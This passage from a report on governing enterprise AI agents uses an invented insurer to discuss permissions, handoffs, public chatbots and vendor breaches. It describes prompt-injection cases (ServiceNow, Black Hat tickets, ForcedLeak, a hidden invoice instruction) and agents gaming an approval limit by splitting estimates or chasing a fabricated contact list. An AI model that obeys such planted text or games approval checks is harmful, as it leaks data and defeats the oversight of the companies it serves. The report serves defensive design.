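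| Behaviour emerges from interaction | Two agents keep overwriting each other's version of a job title |

Kim and colleagues, whose work the Australian study cites, evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. A second model is therefore a weaker check than a second person with different training might be. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that models summarising meetings with several parties leaked private information in roughly 40 per cent of cases, even when explicitly instructed to protect it.

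Errors can also spread through shared files without any agent sending a message. Reid and colleagues recount a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. One model referred to a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. Another created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. At an insurer, one agent might similarly save an invented approval to a shared folder, and another might rely on it.

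### Agents that connect by default

A company can end up with a chain of agents without designing one, because some platforms let agents find and call each other by default. The Hacker News (2025) describes three such defaults in ServiceNow's Now Assist. The default language model supports discovery between agents, the platform automatically puts agents in the same team, and publishing an agent makes it discoverable to the others.

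These defaults make it easier for agents to cooperate, but they also extend what a prompt injection can reach. The security vendor AppOmni found that malicious text in the data one agent reads could make it use other agents on its team, even with ServiceNow's protection features switched on. An agent that only summarises tickets could then cause changes it has no permission to make itself. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted reference work on deployed agents, classes this as risk research, not an incident. It also notes that administrators can restrict who may discover or invoke an agent. AppOmni recommends supervising agents' actions, turning off settings that let agents override supervision, and separating agents with different duties.

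Microsoft's Copilot Studio has a similar default. According to Zenity Labs, the research arm of another security vendor, new agents have the "Connected agents" setting turned on, which lets anyone with editing rights to an agent connect their own agent to it. Zenity found that the owner could not see those connections within Copilot Studio, but it has a reason to stress this gap because it sells a product that shows them. In a notice about connected agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft directs administrators to an inventory where they can view and manage connections, so visibility may depend on which product a company uses. Microsoft also acknowledges in the notice that letting agents query each other expands AI's use of customer data.

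Ordinary software can also link agents. The CIO.com article describes research presented at the Black Hat security conference in which an attacker emailed a company's support address. The support system copied the message into the developers' ticket system, where a coding agent read it and followed its hidden instruction to extract secret keys. The message travelled through ticket sharing that was presumably set up before either department used agents, and no agent called another.

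The insurer's register lists the agents that each agent can call. It should also list the agents that can call each one, because HR may not notice when another department's agent starts using the leave assistant. It is safer to put every new agent in its own team and allow connections one at a time, with both owners' agreement. Platforms change their defaults, so someone has to recheck the settings after an upgrade.

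### Barriers between departments

Banks faced a version of this problem long before they had agents. A bank's advisers may know about an unannounced takeover while its traders buy and sell shares in the companies involved. Information barriers separate the two groups' files and often their offices. If an adviser needs to share this information with someone on the trading side, compliance staff record who received it and restrict what that person may trade.

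David Brewer and Michael Nash turned this practice into a formal access rule in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). Their model sorts confidential files by client and groups competing clients together. At first, a consultant may open any client's files. After opening one bank's files, the consultant can't open a competing bank's but can still open an oil company's. A person's access therefore depends on both their job and what they have already read.

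A second rule controls writing. Suppose one consultant works for bank A and the oil company, while another works for bank B and the same oil company. The first could copy bank A's plans into the oil company's files, where the second could read them. The rule prevents this by barring anyone who can read one client's confidential files from writing to another client's files.

Both rules suit agents because they take account of what a program has already done, which ordinary permissions don't. The insurer could allow a support agent to read reorganisation plans or to answer staff questions, but not both in the same task. Once the agent had opened the plans, the software around it would block any reply to staff. A stricter rule could limit which individually harmless sources an agent may combine, although someone would first have to work out which combinations matter.

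Unlike a consultant, who can't forget a client's plans, an agent can start each task with an empty context, so reading the plans on Monday need not stop it from answering questions on Tuesday. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate context for each task and each principal to keep one person's data out of another's answers. The separation fails if the agent carries notes from one task to the next in its memory or in a shared file.

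### Intersecting permissions and passing on authority

Intersecting permissions means allowing only what every limit permits. The insurer can require each step the onboarding agent takes to be one that the caller may ask for, the task requires, and the department that owns the system allows. Adding permissions together would instead let the agent take any step that at least one role allows.

Limiting the agent to operations that all three employees' roles allow would be useless, because an HR coordinator, an IT administrator and a payroll clerk have no operation in common. The departments need to create narrower operations that they can safely open to others. IT might create one called "request a standard login for a confirmed new starter" and allow HR coordinators to use it. Neither the coordinator nor the agent could create a login directly, but both could request one from IT's system within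 limits that IT sets.

The same approach works for answers. If one source is open to HR and managers and another to managers and finance, an answer that combines them should go only to managers. This only partly solves the mosaic problem, because two facts that everyone may see can still reveal something sensitive when combined. For known cases, such as unannounced appointments, HR has to restrict access to the combined information.

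When one agent passes work to another, the request has to include the original caller's authority. Otherwise IT's agent can tell only that the request came from HR's agent, and it may become a confused deputy. The tokens described earlier, which name the user and the agent separately, can be extended to cover a chain of agents. IT's agent would receive a token showing that a particular HR coordinator made the request, that the onboarding agent passed it on, and that it covers one standard login for one person. Reid and colleagues advise narrowing the authority at every step, so that no agent can pass on more than it received.

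A valid request can also become invalid while it waits. Suppose a candidate accepts a job on Thursday, HR's agent schedules the login for Monday, and the candidate withdraws on Friday. If IT's agent relies on Thursday's approval, it will create a working login for someone who never joined. Yu, Rabhi and colleagues therefore recommend that authority passed to another agent expire, and that the system check it again when the action runs. Cancelling the task should also stop any agents it started. Reid and colleagues suggest a time limit on each agent in case the signal to stop never arrives.

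### Handoffs with fixed fields

Many handoff failures come from free text, and a form with fixed fields prevents some of them. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company assistant for a trip to Sydney. The assistant sends a booking agent a sentence that omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent fills in what is usual for executives and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, those two fields would be empty, and the booking agent would ask for the missing details.

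The insurer's form for a new login might contain an employee number, a start date, a job code and the name of the person who approved the request. Ordinary software can reject a form with an empty field or an unknown job code before any model reads it. The form also leaves less room for hidden instructions or private details that IT doesn't need, particularly if it has no field for comments.

Even a form can contain more data than the agent needs. Reid and colleagues describe replacing sensitive values with placeholders. The onboarding agent might work with the placeholder "bank account 1", and trusted software would insert the real number only after checking that the payroll system is allowed to receive it. If someone tricked the agent into emailing the account details, the email would contain only the placeholder.

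Companies can also write handoff rules into an agent's instructions. Liu (2026), in *Contractual Skills*, proposes a standard layout for such instructions, with sections on permissions, human approval and when to pass work on. Liu rewrote eight public instruction files in this layout and tested both versions with six models. The rate of critical errors fell from 8.3 to 1.3 per cent, but the tasks were synthetic, and two of the six models scored the results, including their own. In a separate test with simulated tools, instructions of this kind usually reduced attempts at high-risk actions, but the effect varied by model. Liu concludes that such instructions don't replace controls at the tool. They help staff and auditors see what an agent should do, but the form and the permissions are still needed to limit its actions.

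### Labels that travel with data

A form doesn't help when the sensitive part is hard to recognise. "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" might become "Improved login security" after two agents summarise it. A filter that looks for the word "Titan" would let the second version through, although it derives from the secret project.

Wu and Gong propose attaching the restriction to the data's origin instead of its wording. A small program runs beside each agent and checks everything going in and out. When the research agent sends its log entry, the program adds a signed label that points to the Titan record and its restrictions. Marketing's agent can rewrite the text, but the label stays with it. Before the email goes out, marketing's program queries the research department's program to check whether that record may be shared externally. It receives only a "no" and blocks the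 email, so marketing never learns what is secret about the project. Text that draws on several sources keeps all their labels.

In Wu and Gong's tests, this system reduced the violation rates of all eight models to between 3.1 and 6.2 per cent. It caught 96 per cent of violations, compared with 74 per cent for a language model that judged each action without information from other departments. But the language model raised no false alarms, while the label system, going by the published figures, blocked about 11 of the 40 legitimate tasks. Wu and Gong had made those tasks resemble violations, so everyday work would probably trigger fewer false alarms. Still, participants in their user study estimated that the system would block under 2 per cent of legitimate operations, which is hard to reconcile with the test result.

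Many companies would also struggle to meet the system's requirements. Someone has to record every restriction in a form that software can check, because the system can't enforce a rule that only a manager knows. The program must match vague phrases such as "the report" to the right record. Wu and Gong also assume that nobody has tricked or taken over the agents. Labels tend to accumulate because each new document inherits the restrictions of all its sources, and staff may start removing labels to get work done.

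A company like the insurer could start more simply by labelling a few sources, such as reorganisation plans and medical reports, and having its software apply the same label to anything an agent writes in a task where those sources were opened. This crude rule would sometimes block a harmless document, but it wouldn't rely on a model to identify sensitive information.

### The onboarding agent with narrower permissions

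The insurer can now replace the onboarding agent's three borrowed roles with narrow requests. HR, IT and finance list what onboarding requires and create the requests to match. The numbers come from the same invented example.

| | Added permissions | Intersected permissions |
|---|---|---|
| HR | Read and change all 40 fields in 3,000 staff records; create new records | Read six fields of one new starter's record; record progress; notify the manager |
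| IT | Create any login and grant any access | Request a standard login; request a laptop |
| Finance | Create payroll entries; enter bank details | Request a payroll entry; request a cost code |
| Total operations | 43 | 7 |
| Pairs of operations across departments | 604 | 16 |

The agent can now access only six items of data at a time in the HR system, down from 120,000. It can no longer invent an employee and pay them, because a coordinator has to create the HR record and a payroll clerk has to approve the payroll entry. New starters enter their own bank details. The agent's permissions also depend on who is using it. An HR coordinator can use all seven operations, while a line manager who asks about a new team member can only see the progress of the task.

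Sixteen pairs are few enough for the three departments to check together. At least one needs attention because the agent reads a job code from the HR record and uses it to request a login. Anyone who can edit the code can therefore influence what access IT grants. That is acceptable for most jobs, but for those with access to payments or medical files, IT can require the new starter's manager to confirm the request in IT's own system, where the agent can't answer on the manager's behalf.

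These limits work with either design. One agent could make all seven requests, or HR's agent could send the same forms to IT's and finance's agents. With so few permissions to divide, the insurer has little reason to accept the extra handoffs, so a single agent is the better choice. Separate agents could become the better choice if onboarding began to require a department's more sensitive data. For example, if new starters could ask for adjustments because of a disability, HR's agent could read the medical details and send IT only the equipment request.

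## Opening an agent to customers and the public

Everyone who uses the onboarding agent works for the insurer, which knows who they are and can discipline anyone who misuses it. The insurer's five external-facing agents take instructions from people the insurer may be unable to identify. The busiest is the policy assistant on its website. Most users want something simple, such as a renewal date, but an attacker can open the same chat window and try to misuse the assistant as often as they like.

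The insurer first has to decide what the assistant will do for anyone, and then what it will do only for logged-in customers. After that, the insurer has to decide which commitments the assistant can make on its behalf and when a member of staff takes over.

### Narrow agents and what they give up

Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that firms were mostly giving external-facing agents high-volume work with little autonomy, because mistakes in front of customers damage a firm's reputation and, in sectors such as finance, may break regulations. Some of these agents turn submitted documents into structured data. Others answer customers' queries by following a handbook of standard procedures, and refuse to answer if they can't find a relevant source.

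When a query needs a specialist, a router agent typically passes it on once, along with the whole conversation, and often only one agent is active at a time. This preserves many of the details that get lost in handoffs between departments.

Following a handbook makes an agent less flexible. It can change an address or explain a renewal, but it may not be able to help a customer who is moving house in the week the policy renews and wants to know which address the new price is based on. Reid and colleagues think it is unclear whether a flexible, highly autonomous agent that deals with the public has any viable use yet. Start-ups accept more risk, but most of those the researchers knew of also supply narrow agents. The researchers spoke to selected firms, so they can't tell how common this pattern is.

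A narrow agent is still open to prompt injection. It just gives an attacker less to gain.

### What works without a login

Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* advises administrators who use Agentforce, the company's platform for building agents, to sort an agent's actions into public and private ones. Public actions, such as describing a product or a company policy, need no login. Private actions use or change a customer's data, for example by updating account details, making a purchase or scheduling an appointment.

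Enterprises have to decide for each action whether it requires a login, because one conversation can include some actions that do and some that don't. The policy assistant can explain to anyone what home insurance normally covers, but a customer has to log in before it opens their policy.

Some actions seem safe to open to the public but aren't. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) describes chatbots that emailed transcripts without properly checking who was asking, which let a researcher use the feature to send phishing emails from the company's own address. A useful test is whether the insurer would mind a stranger doing the same thing a thousand times in a night. It would object to a thousand emails, but not to a thousand explanations of home insurance, apart from the computing bill.

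The documents that a public assistant searches need the same care. If someone adds an internal underwriting guide to them, any visitor may be able to get its contents.

### The agent user's permissions set the limit

Salesforce's employee agents run under the user's login. Visitors to a public website have no login, so a service agent there runs under a dedicated account, called the agent user, which an administrator sets up. This account's permissions determine what the agent can read and change, regardless of who is using it. This is own-identity access, which the policy assistant also uses on its vendor's platform.

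Suppose the insurer has 400,000 customers with one policy each. A visitor who hasn't logged in isn't entitled to see any policies, and a customer who has logged in is entitled to see only their own. But the assistant's account can read all 400,000 whether or not the person using it has logged in.

Salesforce recommends giving agents the minimum permissions they need and reviewing those permissions regularly. For the policy assistant, this means removing its account's access to bank details, medical reports and claim notes. The account still needs access to all 400,000 customers' policies, because any customer might log in and ask about theirs. A separate control therefore has to limit each conversation to the policy of the customer who is logged in.

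The insurer can at least separate conversations with logged-in customers from those with visitors who haven't logged in. If the assistant for these visitors runs under an account that has no access to policies, nothing they type can make it retrieve one.

### Tying each request to one customer

How a company verifies a customer depends on where the chat takes place. On a customer portal built with Salesforce, the agent can take the customer's account and contact IDs from the existing login session. On a company's own website or app, developers have to connect the chat session to the site's login and securely pass on an identifier, such as an email address, for the private action to check. Verification is more awkward in messaging apps because it has to happen during the conversation, for example through a login with a standard provider.

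As with the leave assistant, the identifier must come from the login, not the chat, so the tool should ignore somebody else's policy number if a customer types it. Customers can also reach the complaints router through the policy assistant, so software should attach the verified customer number to whatever the assistant passes on.

An email address identifies a customer but doesn't prove that the person typing it is that customer. Salesforce supplies an action called "Identify Customer by Email" that companies can use as part of a verification process. It also recommends strong methods, such as two-factor authentication, for private actions.

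AppOmni found that a publicly reachable chatbot interface in ServiceNow's software linked requests to existing users by email address alone, with no second check of identity. The interface did require a secret, but ServiceNow had shipped the same one to all its customers. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. ServiceNow warned in an advisory that an outsider could impersonate a user and "perform the operations that the impersonated user is entitled to perform" (The Hacker News, 2026). The flaw's severity score was 9.3 out of 10.

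AppOmni judged that the identity flaw would have been fairly minor without agents, since an impostor could have done little more than send misleading messages to support staff. Agents made it serious because someone posing as an administrator could get an agent to create a new account with full privileges. The agent in AppOmni's demonstration was an example that came with the product and could create records of any kind. ServiceNow has since removed that agent.

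Active agents could also run through this interface even if nobody had connected them to a chat channel. The insurer should therefore check which other agents share a platform with its public one, and switch off those it doesn't use.

### Approval before a token is issued

The insurer can ask the customer to approve each change to a policy. In Ping Identity's example, the customer asks the chatbot for a switch to monthly payments. The chatbot is registered with the insurer's login system, but registration alone doesn't give it enough access to change a payment plan. It therefore requests a token, and the login system sends a notification to the customer's phone. The login system issues the token only after the customer approves. The chatbot then presents the token to the server that holds its tools, and that server updates the payment plan.

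The method is called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, or CIBA. "Backchannel" means that the approval travels outside the chat, so an attacker who controls the conversation can't also supply the approval. No token for that change exists until the customer approves it, whereas an agent user has its permissions at all times.

Each arrangement relies on a different part of the system to keep one customer's policy from another:

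| Arrangement | Policies within reach in one conversation | What protects other customers' policies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent user alone | 400,000 | Only the model's instructions |
| Agent user, with the customer number taken from the login | 1, if the tool works correctly | The look-up tool |
| Token limited to one customer's approved change | 1 | The policy system, which checks the token |

The last arrangement is the strongest, but it depends on details that Ping Identity's example doesn't specify. The token should cover one change to one policy and expire within minutes. The notification should describe the change, because a customer who sees only "Approve request from your insurer?" may approve a cancellation, thinking it is a new payment date. Customers would soon stop reading notifications if they had to approve every look-up, so the insurer is better off asking for approval only when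 something changes and relying on the login for look-ups.

### Public forms that led to internal data

Verifying customers doesn't protect an agent from text that a stranger leaves for it to read later. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns entries in a public web form into records of possible customers, or leads, in a company's customer database. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma Security found that malicious text in one of these records could cause an Agentforce agent to disclose data from the database. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. Its severity score was 9.4 out of 10.

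A company that used Agentforce and had a public form could have been at risk even if it offered no chatbot. Its marketing department might have set up the form years before anyone there knew about AI agents.

A Salesforce spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products, that the company's patches prevent Agentforce agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. The patches closed one route for leaking data, but the agents could still read text submitted by strangers. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a later Agentforce flaw that also began with a public lead form but could leak data by email.

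Capsule Security found that flaw, according to *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. Capsule found a similar one in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, where the text arrived through a SharePoint form. Researchers discovered both flaws, as they did EchoLeak, and Microsoft and Salesforce have released patches.

Both Salesforce cases had all the elements of the "lethal trifecta". Salesforce Ben's list of precautions includes strict checks on what people enter in forms. Those checks work for a telephone number, which should contain only digits, but a box labelled "Tell us more" has to accept almost anything. The insurer should therefore restrict the agent that reads such a form. An agent that sorts requests for quotes needs to read one request and choose a category from a list. It doesn't need to read other people's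 requests or send email.

### What the agent may commit the insurer to

An agent can also cost a company money by giving a customer a wrong answer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at the ordinary price and then applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

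Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. A link to the correct policy didn't help Air Canada, because Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, a total of C$812.02.

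The decision carries limited weight. Business Law Today points out that it does not come from a court. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so the case offers little guidance on language models in particular.

Still, the reasoning is useful to anyone deploying an agent. Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which required Rivers to find that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company that can show how it tested and corrected its agent might have a better defence, although the decision doesn't specify how much care is enough. It also leaves open whether contract terms could protect a company, because Air Canada never produced the terms it relied on.

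Air Canada had to pay because its customer reasonably relied on a false statement from its chatbot, regardless of whether the chatbot had the power to grant refunds. An insurer that stops its assistant from changing policies therefore removes only part of the risk. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that their policy covers floods, the customer may not buy flood cover elsewhere and could be uninsured if a flood destroys their house.

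The insurer can let the policy assistant explain products, quote a customer's policy and complete changes that are easy to reverse, such as switching to monthly payments. It should not let the assistant cancel a policy, change what it covers, waive an excess (the part of a claim that the customer pays) or decide whether a particular loss is covered. The policy system can enforce the limits on changes by rejecting prohibited changes requested from the assistant's account.

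Limits on statements are harder to enforce, because a sentence in a chat doesn't have to pass through the policy system. Ordinary software can help by taking figures such as the excess straight from the policy record and displaying the exact policy wording beside the assistant's explanation. The explanation can still be wrong, and Moffatt's case suggests that displaying the correct wording beside it may not be a defence.

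### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) confirms that the article's obligations began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, deferred only some of them.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include customer-support chatbots among the systems they cover. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but national authorities will use them.

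The system's provider must design the notice into it. A provider can be a company that develops a chatbot, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. If the insurer offers the policy assistant in the EU under its own brand, it shouldn't assume that only the platform's vendor is responsible. The contract should specify who adds the notice and who checks that it still appears after an update.

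Customers must get the notice by their first interaction, in a clear and accessible form. For a customer-service chatbot, the law firm CMS suggests "You are interacting with an AI system". For phone calls, the European Commission recommends a spoken statement at the start and does not consider a distinctive tone sufficient by itself. The Act makes an exception where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with AI. If the insurer relied on this exception, it could omit one line of text but would have to argue that its customers found the use of AI obvious.

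Under the guidelines, providers must design agents to disclose that they are AI and to identify the person or organisation they act for. An insurer's agent that books a repairer by email, for example, would have to make clear that it is an AI agent acting for the insurer.

A reply needs no notice if a staff member acting as the customer's main contact has properly reviewed and sent it. The duty to give notice still applies if staff are merely able to step in.

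The European Commission and national authorities have had enforcement powers since 2 August. According to CMS, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Since 2 December, this duty has also covered systems that were on the market before August.

A notice that customers are talking to an AI agent doesn't make them responsible for its wrong answers. Air Canada lost the Moffatt case even though both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee.

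### When a person takes over

The policy assistant should hand a conversation to an employee when the customer asks for one, when it can't find a source for an answer, or when the request goes beyond what it may complete alone. The employee should receive the whole conversation and the verified customer number, so the customer doesn't have to start again. If nobody is available at night, the assistant can open a service request and leave the question unanswered until morning.

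Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant has 50,000 conversations a month and makes a mistake in 1 per cent of them, whatever the subject. If its authority is not limited, it completes them all itself. The limit would restrict it to drafting replies in the conversations that could be most costly, and a member of staff would check each draft and reply.

| Type of conversation | Number a month | Mistakes at 1% | Who completes it under the limit |
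|---|---|---|---|
| General product questions | 32,000 | 320 | The assistant |
| Facts from the customer's own policy | 10,000 | 100 | The assistant |
| Whether a particular loss is covered | 5,000 | 50 | Staff |
| Changes that are easy to reverse | 2,000 | 20 | The assistant |
| Cancellations and changes to cover | 1,000 | 10 | Staff |
| Total | 50,000 | 500 | |

Staff would handle 6,000 conversations, or 12 per cent. If they caught nine in ten of the assistant's mistakes, 6 of the 60 costly ones would get through. The total number of mistakes getting through would fall only from 500 to 446, so a manager looking at the overall error rate might conclude that the limit had achieved little.

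At five minutes each, the 6,000 checks would take 500 hours of staff time a month. If staff time costs £30 an hour, the insurer would pay £15,000 to prevent 54 costly mistakes, or about £278 each. That is probably worth paying when one of those mistakes could leave a family without flood cover. If the assistant made mistakes in only 0.2 per cent of conversations, the same checks would prevent about 11 a month, at nearly £1,400 each. The insurer might then let it complete some conversations alone, starting with those where a mistake would cost least.

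The calculation overstates the benefit of the limit because it assumes the assistant recognises every coverage question. The policy system can reliably reject a cancellation, but a model has to recognise that a customer is asking about cover, which customers don't always make clear. "The kitchen ceiling has come down, what do I do?" may be a request for a plumber's number or a question about cover. If the assistant failed to recognise one coverage question in ten, it would answer 500 of them itself and get about 5 wrong.

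Mistakes may also be unevenly spread. Reid and colleagues warn that a single flaw can recur in every running copy of an agent. One outdated page about excesses could cause 300 of the month's 500 mistakes, all giving the same wrong figure. Correcting the page would stop the error at once, but the insurer would still need records of the conversations to find the 300 customers who had already received the wrong figure.

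## Admitting agents run by vendors, partners and customers

The insurer can correct its own policy assistant, but it can't rewrite a repair garage's agent, a customer's personal assistant or the five vendor-governed agents on its register. It controls only what these agents can reach in its systems, for how long and on what terms.

A vendor normally signs a contract, and a partner on a shared platform accepts the platform's rules. But a customer's assistant may log in with the customer's password and give no sign that it is an agent.

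### Who secures what in a vendor's agent

OpenAI divides agents by who operates them. A company runs an enterprise-managed agent on infrastructure it controls, although a model provider still processes whatever the agent sends to the model. With a platform-managed agent, a provider runs the platform and the harness and takes on some of the security work.

| Task | Enterprise-managed agent | Platform-managed agent |
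|---|---|---|
| Secure the computers and the harness | The company | The platform |
| Keep one customer's data apart from another's | The model provider, for data sent to the model | The platform |
| Protect stored credentials | The company | The platform, if it stores them |
| Decide who may call the agent | The company | The company |
| Decide which data and systems it can reach | The company | The company |
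| Decide when a person must approve an action | The company | The company |

The company is responsible for the last three rows in both cases. This division suits OpenAI, which sells its own platform, but it is also realistic, since a platform provider can't know which of the insurer's folders contain medical reports. The weakness is that someone at the company has to make these decisions. An employee who installs an app and clicks "accept" makes them for everyone, probably without realising it.

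OpenAI also distinguishes agents by where the harness runs, which affects where the insurer can put a security boundary. A local harness runs on the company's laptop or server and may run commands and open files there, so the boundary has to be on that machine. A remote harness runs elsewhere and usually gets access through a token, so the boundary is what the token permits. In hybrid execution, a remote harness sends requests to a connector inside the company's network, where the company can check every request. OpenAI stresses that the connector remains the company's responsibility even though a remote agent starts the request.

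Vendors also change what their products can do. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector write, and advises keeping new actions switched off until their owner has reviewed them. This is harder with a vendor's agent because the vendor decides when to update it. A read-only token still limits the agent to reading after an update.

### The invoice matcher, component by component

The insurer's invoice matcher shows how one agent can have several boundaries. It is a hybrid agent because the insurer governs it but suppliers write the invoices it reads. Suppose it is a feature of rented software and uses hybrid execution, so the harness runs on the vendor's servers and a connector runs on the insurer's network.

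| Component | Who controls it | Rule at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming invoices | Suppliers write them | The mail system passes on invoices only from registered suppliers |
| Instructions | The insurer | The vendor can't change them without the insurer's agreement |
| Harness | The vendor | The contract requires separation from other customers' data |
| Model | The vendor's model provider | The contract limits how long the provider keeps the text |
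| Connector | The insurer | It offers two operations: look up one purchase order, and mark an invoice as matched or unmatched |
| Finance password | The insurer | It stays in the connector and never reaches the harness or the model |
| Finance system | The insurer | It rejects payments and changes to bank details from this account |

A supplier, or someone who has broken into a supplier's email, might hide an instruction in an invoice for the agent to change the supplier's bank details. The mail rule won't stop it because the sender is registered, and the model may follow it. But the connector has no operation for changing bank details, and the finance system would reject the change anyway. At worst, the hidden text could directly cause a false invoice to be marked as matched, and someone in finance would still have to approve payment.

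A breach at the vendor is different, because the insurer has no technical control over the harness or the model. An intruder there could read the invoices and purchase orders that the vendor had kept. If the agent handles 2,000 invoices a month, the intruder could read about 2,000 if the vendor deletes them after a month, or about 24,000 if it keeps them for a year. The intruder could also pose as the agent and send requests to the connector, so the connector should limit how many purchase orders it returns in an hour.

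### Two breaches through vendors' tokens

Two recent breaches each began at a vendor whose software held tokens for its customers' systems. The first involved Drift, a chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, which many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from those databases, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft later said that the attackers had entered its code repository months earlier, then took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment.

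With the tokens, the attackers could read whatever each company had allowed Drift to read. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, reported that they copied the text of its support cases, where customers sometimes paste credentials. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them. A chat agent that passes on sales enquiries probably doesn't need access to years of support correspondence, so narrower access would have reduced the loss.

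Okta reported that someone tried to access its Salesforce system with a stolen token and failed, because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. This restriction is inexpensive, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who sends requests from the vendor's own servers. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the Drift tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began.

The companies in the Drift case had chosen their supplier, but in the second breach one employee appears to have made that choice for the whole company. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) describes its AI Office Suite, launched in June 2025, as a workspace where consumers could use AI agents to build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, signed up with a work account and approved "Allow All" permissions, according to the security company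 Field Effect.

In *What the Vercel Context AI Incident Means for You*, Agarwal explains what happens after such a click. Google issues the app an access token and a refresh token, which the app can use to get new access tokens later. The app stores both on its own servers so that it can act for the user. An attacker who broke into Context.ai's cloud environment stole the employee's tokens along with others. Trend Micro traces the break-in to Lumma Stealer, malware that steals credentials, which infected Context.ai in about February 2026.

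The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports that the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into Vercel's internal systems. Check Point's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026) lists employee information, internal logs and some environment variables among the data reached. Environment variables are settings that an application reads when it runs, and they can include keys to other services. Some of the exposed variables belonged to Vercel's customers, which is why Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls this a double supply chain attack. Vercel said the data did not include its most sensitive secrets. Vercel (2026) disclosed the breach on 19 April and closed the incident on 16 October.

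Under OpenAI's division of work, Context.ai was responsible for protecting the tokens it stored, and Vercel for limiting the access it granted. Vercel had no control over Context.ai's servers, but it could have required an administrator to approve any app that asked for broad access to work accounts. A tool that builds presentations could have worked with only the files its user selected. An end date on the access grant would have helped only if it had passed before the theft.

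Context.ai says its enterprise product runs in customers' own environments and was unaffected by the incident. Vercel was not an enterprise customer, so any protections in Context.ai's enterprise contracts would not have covered it. Companies that search for access grants, as the insurer did to compile its register, should therefore look first for consumer products connected to work accounts.

### A partner's agent on a shared platform

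Suppose the insurer joins a platform for arranging car repairs, along with five other insurers and 200 garages. A garage's agent submits an estimate, and the insurer's agent requests photographs, then approves the work or refers the decision to a person. Each organisation runs its own agent under common rules, an arrangement Reid and colleagues call federated governance.

The rules have to cover what each organisation would otherwise decide alone. For the repair platform, they might specify which claim details a garage may receive, how long it may keep them, which agents may commit their owners to a price, and who pays when an agent orders the wrong part. They also need to give someone the power to suspend a member, because otherwise each insurer would have to block a misbehaving agent separately.

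The members also need a way to recognise each other. The platform's operator can check all 206 members once and issue each agent a credential, which is simpler than having every insurer check every garage, a total of 1,200 pairs. Trust is then mediated, meaning that an insurer accepts a garage's agent because the operator vouches for it. But a careless check by the operator affects all six insurers, and anyone who steals the operator's signing key could impersonate any garage.

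The insurer can see the messages a garage's agent sends, but not the agent's instructions, the model behind it or what happens to the claim details afterwards. The garage may use a second vendor's agent to order parts, and the insurer may never learn that this agent has the customer's address. The insurer can refuse a request and ask the operator to suspend the garage, but it can't stop the garage's agent or make it delete anything.

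Reid and colleagues also warn that new failures arise because members' incentives differ. For example, the insurer might let its agent approve estimates under £1,000 without photographs. A garage's agent that tries different ways of getting work approved could discover that a £2,400 repair goes through faster as three estimates of £800. This could happen without anyone at the garage intending fraud, and each estimate would look normal. A limit on each claim's total would catch this, because the second estimate would bring the total to £1,600 and send the claim to a person. The insurer can apply that limit in its own claims system without anyone else's agreement, which makes it more dependable than a platform rule against splitting estimates.

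If the insurer and the garage have a dispute, their records may be the only way to settle it. If the platform gives each repair a reference number and both agents must include it in every message, investigators can match the two companies' logs. They still won't know why the garage's agent acted as it did unless the rules also require the garage to keep a record of the agent's reasons and hand it over.

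### What protocols and identity standards settle

Technical standards can help agents from different organisations connect, but they leave most questions about trust unanswered. Google announced the best-known protocol, Agent2Agent or A2A, in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation took it over that June. An agent using A2A publishes a "card" listing its skills, its address and the kinds of login it accepts, and other agents can then send it tasks in a standard format. The designers deliberately let agents work together without revealing their memory, tools or internal reasoning. This protects a garage's business secrets, but it also means the insurer can't use the protocol to inspect how the garage's agent works.

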